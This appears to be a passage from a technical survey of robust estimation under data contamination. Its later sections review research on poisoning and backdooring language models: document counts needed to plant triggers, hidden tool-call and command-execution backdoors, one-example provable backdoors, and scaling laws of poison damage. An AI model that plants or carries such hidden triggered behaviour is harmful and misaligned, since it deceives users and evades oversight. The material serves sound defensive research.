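The method moves down the list as long as all the ranges share a point, and it can report any such point. Here it stops at 0.04 and might report 0.05.

The proof uses the fact that every range from the true level upwards contains the truth. These ranges therefore always overlap, and the method never stops before it reaches the true level. The reported point and the truth both lie in the range for the true level, so they are at most twice the guaranteed error apart. A simpler version that only compares distances between pairs of estimates gives a factor of three instead of two. The true level may fall between two listed values, but a finer list makes the resulting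 loss small.

*Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) uses this result to show that learning a class of distributions with a known contamination level is often equivalent to learning it with an unknown one. In practice, a wrong guess at the level may not matter much even without the method. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) corrupted 20% of the data and varied the assumed level from 1% to 46%. Most estimators performed almost identically throughout. The exception, a gradient-descent method, did worse when the assumed level was too low.

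The method fails if the standard deviation σ of the clean data is unknown as well as the contamination level ε. Suppose 90% of the records are 0 and 10% are 21. The data may all be clean, with a mean of 2.1, or 10% may be contaminated and every clean record 0, which makes the clean mean 0. If either ε or σ is known, an estimator can achieve an error of order σ√ε. This is zero in both cases, because ε is zero in the first and σ is zero in the second, but no single estimate can equal both 2.1 and 0. Jain and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no estimator can adapt to both unknowns.

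### Confidence intervals

The estimate of 0.05 in the table has no usable margin of error. The ranges down to 0.04 overlap, but they could also overlap by chance when 10% of the data is false. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) makes the same point about Lepski's method, the general technique behind this kind of adaptation. The method selects a good estimator but doesn't provide the size of its error.

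For the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the best interval has a length of order 1/√n + ε if the analyst knows ε. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* proves that if the analyst knows only that ε is at most 0.05, the best length is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The first term remains even if the data are perfectly clean. Suppose a million clean records follow N(0,1). The true centre might instead be 0.01, with an attacker arranging 5% of the records to make the total look like N(0,1). The attacker can do this where the density of N(0,1) is at least 0.95 times that of N(0.01,1), which is true for all values below about 5.1. A million clean records contain a larger value only about 14% of the time, so the analyst cannot rule out a centre of 0.01, although it is ten times the standard error of the mean. For a centre of 0.005, the density condition holds up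 to about 10.3, a value that clean data exceed about once in 10²⁴ records.

The optimal interval combines many quantiles. For a range of values t, it takes a quantile in the lower tail and moves it up by about t to estimate the centre. False records can push this estimate too high by at most about 2/t, so subtracting that amount gives a lower limit for the centre. The upper tail gives an upper limit in the same way, and the interval keeps the tightest limits. The formula does not use ε, but when there is less contamination, quantiles farther out in the tails become useful and give tighter limits.

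The interval's length is optimal only up to a constant factor. With a million clean records, the 95% interval from this formula is about 0.9 long. An analyst who instead assumes the maximum contamination of 5% can take the median, allow 0.066 for bias on each side, and get an interval about 0.14 long, including sampling error. The adaptive interval would need an astronomically large sample to become shorter than that.

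For some distributions, no interval can improve on the order of this cautious approach. The Laplace distribution's density falls like e^(−|x|) on both sides of its centre, so shifting it by r changes the density by a factor of at most e^r at every point. With 5% contamination, an attacker can completely hide any shift up to log(1/0.95) = 0.051. The analyst then can't tell whether the centre is 0 or 0.051, however many clean records the sample contains. A hidden shift in a normal distribution can eventually be detected because its tails are lighter.

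Restricting the false records can reduce how much an unknown ε lengthens the interval. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) assumes that the attacker can shift the means of some records but that all records have the same normal measurement noise. The optimal interval is then longer than with a known ε by a polynomial factor rather than an exponential one. If the size σ of the noise is also unknown, no interval can be shorter than order σn^(−1/8), or 0.18σ for a million records. The effect of not knowing ε also depends on the structure of the data. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, construct an optimal interval for a proportion with unknown ε. They also show that in a random network where an attacker controls some of the nodes, the probability of a link is as easy to estimate as the binomial proportion,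 but no interval for it can adapt to an unknown ε.

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the normal result to d dimensions. The best diameter of a confidence region is of order

1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

and constructing it means combining intervals along every direction, which is too slow in high dimensions. Their faster method starts from a robust estimate of the mean. It then looks for a way to reweight the records so that their moments up to degree m match those of a normal distribution centred on that estimate. This adds a term of order 1/√m to the diameter and takes a number of records and steps of order d^(cm), for some constant c. With d = 100 and c = 1, reducing the extra term from 0.5 to 0.25 means raising m from 4 to 16, and the number of records from 10⁸ to 10³².

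They also prove that statistical query algorithms cannot avoid a trade-off of this form. Point estimation involves no comparable trade-off, because a polynomial-time algorithm attains the best order of error, √(d/n) + ε, without knowing ε.

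## 2022 to 2026: counts of poisoned examples and trained neural networks

Most of the bounds so far assume that an adversary can change at most a fraction ε of the data. An attacker who publishes poisoned documents on the web has to produce each one, so the number of documents is often a better measure of the attacker's effort than ε. A conjecture from 2022 implies that the number of poisoned examples a good defence can tolerate grows in proportion to the training set. In experiments on language models, however, the number an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the training set.

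### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suppose that the best learner needs n clean examples before it is likely to label a given test input correctly. They conjecture that with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than order N/n poisoned ones. Above this limit, the lethal dose, an adversary who knows the clean distribution and can add and remove examples can make the learner no better than random guessing on that input. With N = 1,000,000 and n = 1,000, the lethal dose is of order 1,000 examples, or 0.1% of the data.

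The conjecture covers only learners that depend on their training data in a reasonable way. A program that ignores its training data and always answers "cat" would label every cat correctly, no matter how much poison the data contained.

The argument for the conjecture compares two possible clean distributions, U and V, under which the test input has different correct labels. Let δ be the total variation distance between U and V.

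1. A learner that is right in both cases must be able to tell U from V. The total variation distance between samples of n records is at most nδ, so this takes at least order 1/δ clean records.
2. The adversary can turn a sample of N records from U into a sample from V by changing δN of them on average. The learner then cannot tell which distribution is the clean one.
3. If n is about 1/δ, the dose δN is about N/n.

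A simple case is a task with 1,000 equally common inputs and unrelated labels. After 1,000 clean examples, a learner has seen the test input with probability 63%, so n is about 1,000. A million examples contain about 1,000 copies of that input, and the adversary needs to relabel only about half of them to reduce the learner to guessing its label. Wang, Levine and Feizi find the same relationship in a task with k groups of inputs, where the learner knows which inputs belong together but must learn each group's label. Here n is of order k, and the lethal dose is of order N/k.

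Their third case has k classes, each with a normal distribution around its own centre. They prove that n is at least of order k/Δ and the lethal dose is at most of order NΔ/k, where Δ is small if the two nearest centres are almost equally far from the test input. This does not prove the conjecture, because n could be much larger than its lower bound. When Δ is small, a learner needs at least order k/Δ² examples, since telling two nearby normal curves apart takes about 1/H² examples rather than 1/TV. Their upper bound on the dose is then much larger than N/n.

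A biased coin shows that the gap can be real. Suppose one input has the label 1 with probability 0.505, and the learner must predict the more common label. The learner needs about 16,000 clean examples to be right 90% of the time, so with a million examples N/n is about 60. But a million clean labels contain about 505,000 ones and 495,000 zeros, so the adversary must change about 5,000 of them to reverse the majority. In general, this learner tolerates on the order of N/√n changes. The conjecture therefore cannot hold with a single constant for all tasks with noisy labels, though it fits tasks in which a few examples settle the answer.

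### Turning efficient learners into defences

A defence can withstand a dose of order N/n by using majority voting, the method behind the targeted guarantees based on VC dimension. In the example, 1,000 classifiers each learn from 1,000 examples. If 80% of them give the correct label and 20% agree on a wrong one, the adversary needs at least 300 poisoned examples to produce a tie. A learner that reached the same accuracy with 500 examples would allow 2,000 classifiers and raise this number to 600.

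Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this on images by adding distorted copies of each training image, which helps a classifier learn from fewer originals. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers reached similar accuracy with half the data, and the number of poisoned images the vote could provably tolerate roughly doubled. On photographs of traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third of the data, and that number more than tripled.

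A defence more robust than voting would be evidence against the conjecture, unless it also needed fewer examples to learn. A nearest-neighbour defence had seemed much more robust than voting when the required accuracy was low. But voting became about as robust when Wang, Levine and Feizi used a nearest-neighbour learner within it, so the earlier advantage seems to have come from a learner that needed fewer examples.

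### A near-constant number of documents

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where an attacker can publish poisoned documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to measure how many such documents an attack takes. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models saw more clean text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

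The attack was meant to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability per token. It is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They generated text from 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

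The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size when it used 250 poisoned documents, but failed when it used 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same fraction for the largest model as for the smallest, it would have required about 5,400 documents.

When model size and training text grow together, extra clean text may do little to dilute the poison, or it may dilute the poison while larger models learn the attack from fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the standard amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, which suggests that extra clean text does little to dilute the poison even when model size stays the same.

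A backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German showed a similar pattern. When poison was added to a later stage of training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, at rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far. In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

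The pretraining result is based on three document counts and one simple behaviour. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Replications and a harder behaviour

Later fine-tuning experiments also found thresholds in the number of poisoned examples, but at different levels. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold near 50 for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs aimed at making a 4-billion-parameter model issue hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The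 amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, so this is a narrower test than the one by Souly and colleagues.

The number of poisoned examples needed may also fall as models grow. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, a backdoor took fewer poisoned examples to plant in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

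*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) studied a more complex behaviour and measured it after post-training on clean data. The backdoor makes a model that can operate a computer run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in five runs on models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if just one of 32 attempts worked.

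When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the attack succeeded more often in larger models. For the more effective of two triggers, the success rate was 13% at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. All these models trained on the same amount of text, so neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share can explain the difference.

Hu and colleagues also tested the other trigger with 50,000 documents and a training set matched to each model's size. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. These results do not show a constant threshold, but each comes from a single run, and repeated runs can differ widely. In three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at a poison rate of 0.1%, success with this trigger ranged from 4% to 20%. The evidence for a near-constant count is therefore much stronger for simple behaviours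 measured right after poisoning than for complex ones that must survive further training.

### Why small ε does not prevent a backdoor

If 250 documents are enough to attack a training set of any size, the fraction needed shrinks towards zero as the set grows. This is consistent with the bounds in ε, partly because their guarantees apply to learners designed to resist contamination, and ordinary training, like the sample mean, has no such defence.

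A vote among 1,000 language models, each trained on a different thousandth of the text, would be much harder to attack than a single model. If 80% of them gave the right answer and 20% agreed on a wrong one, 250 poisoned documents could not reverse the result. But each model would have only 260 million tokens, instead of the 260 billion used for the largest model in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The vote would protect only the answers that models trained on so little text could get right.

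Most of the bounds limit the average error on clean inputs, which hardly ever contain a trigger. If a clean input contains the trigger with probability π, the average error is at least π times the error on clean inputs that contain it. A bound b on the average error therefore limits the error on inputs with the trigger only to b/π.

For a classifier with ε = 0.0000016, the share of poisoned text in the largest model's training data, the limit on the error rate under nasty noise is 2ε, or 0.0000032. If one clean input in a billion contains the trigger, the limit on the error rate for inputs with the trigger, b/π, is 3,200. This limit is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Targeted guarantees based on VC dimension do not help either, because they also average over test inputs drawn from the clean distribution.

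The lethal dose conjecture concerns individual inputs, so it applies to an input with a trigger. But n, the number of clean examples needed, depends on what the learner assumes. A learner that can assume the trigger is meaningless can learn the right response from ordinary text. If the trigger might have a real meaning, the learner cannot determine the right response from clean text that never contains it. Then n is infinite, N/n is zero, and a few poisoned examples may be the only evidence the learner has about the trigger.

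### The statistics of backdoors

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analyse error on clean inputs separately from error on inputs with the trigger. A fraction ε of the training examples contains the trigger and the attacker's label, which is a special case of Huber contamination. They call an attack successful if both errors of the poisoned model are at most a constant multiple of a clean model's error on clean inputs.

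They find that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples, the size and direction of the trigger's change to an input, and the distribution of the clean data. An attack is easier if inputs with the trigger fall where clean data are scarce, because few clean examples there counteract the poisoned ones.

Apart from other terms, the upper bound on the triggered error grows like r/ε, where r is the model's average error on the poisoned training distribution. Inputs with the trigger make up only a fraction ε of that distribution, so a large error on them adds little to the average. If r is 0.001, the bound is 0.02 at ε = 0.05, which implies that the backdoor works. If only one example in 100,000 is poisoned, the bound is 100 and gives no information about whether the backdoor works.

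Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their results cover linear classifiers, linear regression and ReLU neural networks. The attacker does not need to see the training data, but must know general facts such as the range of the inputs and how the learner trains the model. Under the theorem's conditions, the backdoor works on every input with high probability.

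Peinemann and colleagues show that one poisoned example among n changes the average clean loss of the best possible predictor by only order 1/n. For linear models, the clean loss may not change at all. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, the model's weight in that direction has no effect on clean predictions, so an attack can alter the weight without changing those predictions. A test on clean data could not reveal such a backdoor, however many records it used.

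In experiments on standard data sets, the attack succeeded every time and caused no visible loss of accuracy on clean data. Peinemann and colleagues do not examine whether a filter would detect the poisoned example. Their theorem does not require the example to resemble clean data, so it does not rule out a simple defence against outliers.

### Average damage to language models

A backdoor can leave average performance almost unchanged, but larger amounts of poison also make a model worse at ordinary text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how this damage depends on the poison rate. They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens. One type of poison contained random text, and the other switched from English to French. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one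 with the same design, training schedule and amount of text.

Every 500 training steps, they compared the two models' perplexity on clean text that neither had seen. If the poisoned model's perplexity is 2% higher, the damage Δ is 0.02. They fitted the results with a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a.

The exponent a determines how much a cleaner data set helps. Halving ε halves the damage if a = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a = 2. Halder and colleagues found that a was near 1 early in training, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both a and C increased with model size.

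### Why smooth training gives ε²

These exponents are surprising because a simple argument gives a = 2. The argument, shown below for a single parameter θ, concerns the *excess risk*, which is the increase in average clean loss and is close to Δ when the damage is small.

1. Training on contaminated data minimises (1 − ε)L_P(θ) + εL_Q(θ), where L_P is the average loss on clean data and L_Q is the average loss on false data.
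2. Let θ₀ be the value that minimises L_P. The slope of L_P is zero there, and its curvature is some h above zero.
3. Let g be the slope of L_Q at θ₀. Near θ₀, the slope of the combined loss is approximately h(θ − θ₀) + εg, so the minimum moves by about −εg/h.
4. The clean loss is flat at θ₀, so a move of this size raises it by only half the curvature times the square of the move, or ε²g²/(2h).

With g = h = 1, the excess risk is 0.00005 at ε = 0.01 and four times that at ε = 0.02. Halder and colleagues prove the general version for many parameters and call it an *analyticity barrier*. If the losses are smooth enough to equal their power series near θ₀, the excess risk can contain only whole powers of ε. The linear term vanishes because training on clean data would end exactly at the minimum.

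The theorem keeps the false distribution fixed as ε shrinks. Minimax bounds let the adversary choose a new one for each ε, which is partly why the ε² rule fails for them.

### Heavy tails and two orders of limits

The other part is a learner that truncates large values. Suppose the probability that a clean value exceeds t falls like t^(−q), where q is the *tail index*, and the learner cuts every value off at a level τ. Truncating the clean values causes a bias of order τ^(−(q−1)), and a fraction ε of false records at the cutoff adds a bias of order ετ. Raising τ reduces the first bias but increases the second. They balance when τ is of order ε^(−1/q), which gives an error of order ε^(1−1/q), the same power of ε as for estimating a mean with bounded q-th moments. The excess risk is proportional to the square of this error, so it is of order ε^(2−2/q), or ε^1.5 at q = 4.

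Halder and colleagues then solve a regression model with many parameters, in which each record provides information about only one. If there are very many records per parameter, every parameter receives clean and false records in the usual proportions, so the calculation above applies to each parameter.

The result changes if the number of records per parameter stays fixed while ε goes to zero. With five records per parameter and ε = 0.001, only about 0.5% of the parameters receive a false record. Those parameters have too few clean records to outweigh the false one, so their estimates move by order τ. Averaged over all parameters, this adds order ετ² to the excess risk instead of (ετ)². Truncating clean records adds order τ^(−q), because it affects only parameters with a record beyond the cutoff. The best cutoff is then of order ε^(−1/(q+2)), and the excess risk is of order ε^(q/(q+2)),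 or ε^0.67 at q = 4.

The table gives the exponents and, ignoring constants, the excess risk at ε = 0.001.

| Tail index q | Exponent, fixed number of records per parameter | Excess risk | Exponent, unlimited records per parameter | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.052 | 0.67 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.032 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.010 | 1.50 | 0.00003 |

Having more records per parameter therefore changes the exponent of ε as well as the constant. The fixed-ratio case has the smaller exponent when q is above about 1.24. In simulations, the fitted exponents matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. At q = 2, the exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as records per parameter decreased.

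Both laws can appear in the same problem when the number of records per parameter is large but limited. With 1,000 records per parameter, a typical parameter receives at least one false record when the poison rate ε is above about 0.001, and the larger exponent should describe the damage. At much lower rates, most parameters receive none, so the smaller exponent applies. A power law fitted at high poison rates may therefore underestimate the damage at very low ones.

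### From the solvable model to language models

These exponents are proved for the regression model, and their link to language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like the cutoff τ. Training quickly fits the combinations of weights that strongly affect the loss and leaves the others largely unlearned. Longer training fits more of these weaker combinations, which reduces the remaining clean error but gives the poison more influence. If the clean error falls like T^(−β) with training time T and the poison's influence grows like T^γ, the two balance at a time that depends on ε, and the damage at that time has the exponent 2β/(β + γ).

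This requires a heavy-tailed distribution of weak directions, with very many that hardly affect the loss. Halder and colleagues found signs of such a distribution in a model with 168 million parameters. They also assume, among other things, that the optimizer's scaling of each weight stays constant late in training and that several other quantities follow power laws. They present the account as a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that experiments have not yet tested several of its assumptions.

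Another weakness is that Halder and colleagues' comparison with the experiments assumes training times close to the balance time. At any fixed training time, their formula for the damage contains only terms in ε and ε². The linear term can appear because real training stops before reaching the minimum of the clean loss, which would explain exponents near 1 early in training. The formula gives a fractional power only if training lasts longer at lower poison rates, matching the increase in the balance time. But the experiments compared different poison rates after similar amounts of training.

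An exponent between 1 and 2 could also come from adding a linear and a quadratic term. If the damage were ε + 20ε², it would be 0.012 at ε = 0.01 and 0.3 at ε = 0.1. A power law through these two points has an exponent of about 1.4, although the formula is smooth. Such a sum with positive coefficients cannot produce an exponent below 1, so the results for the smaller models need a different explanation.
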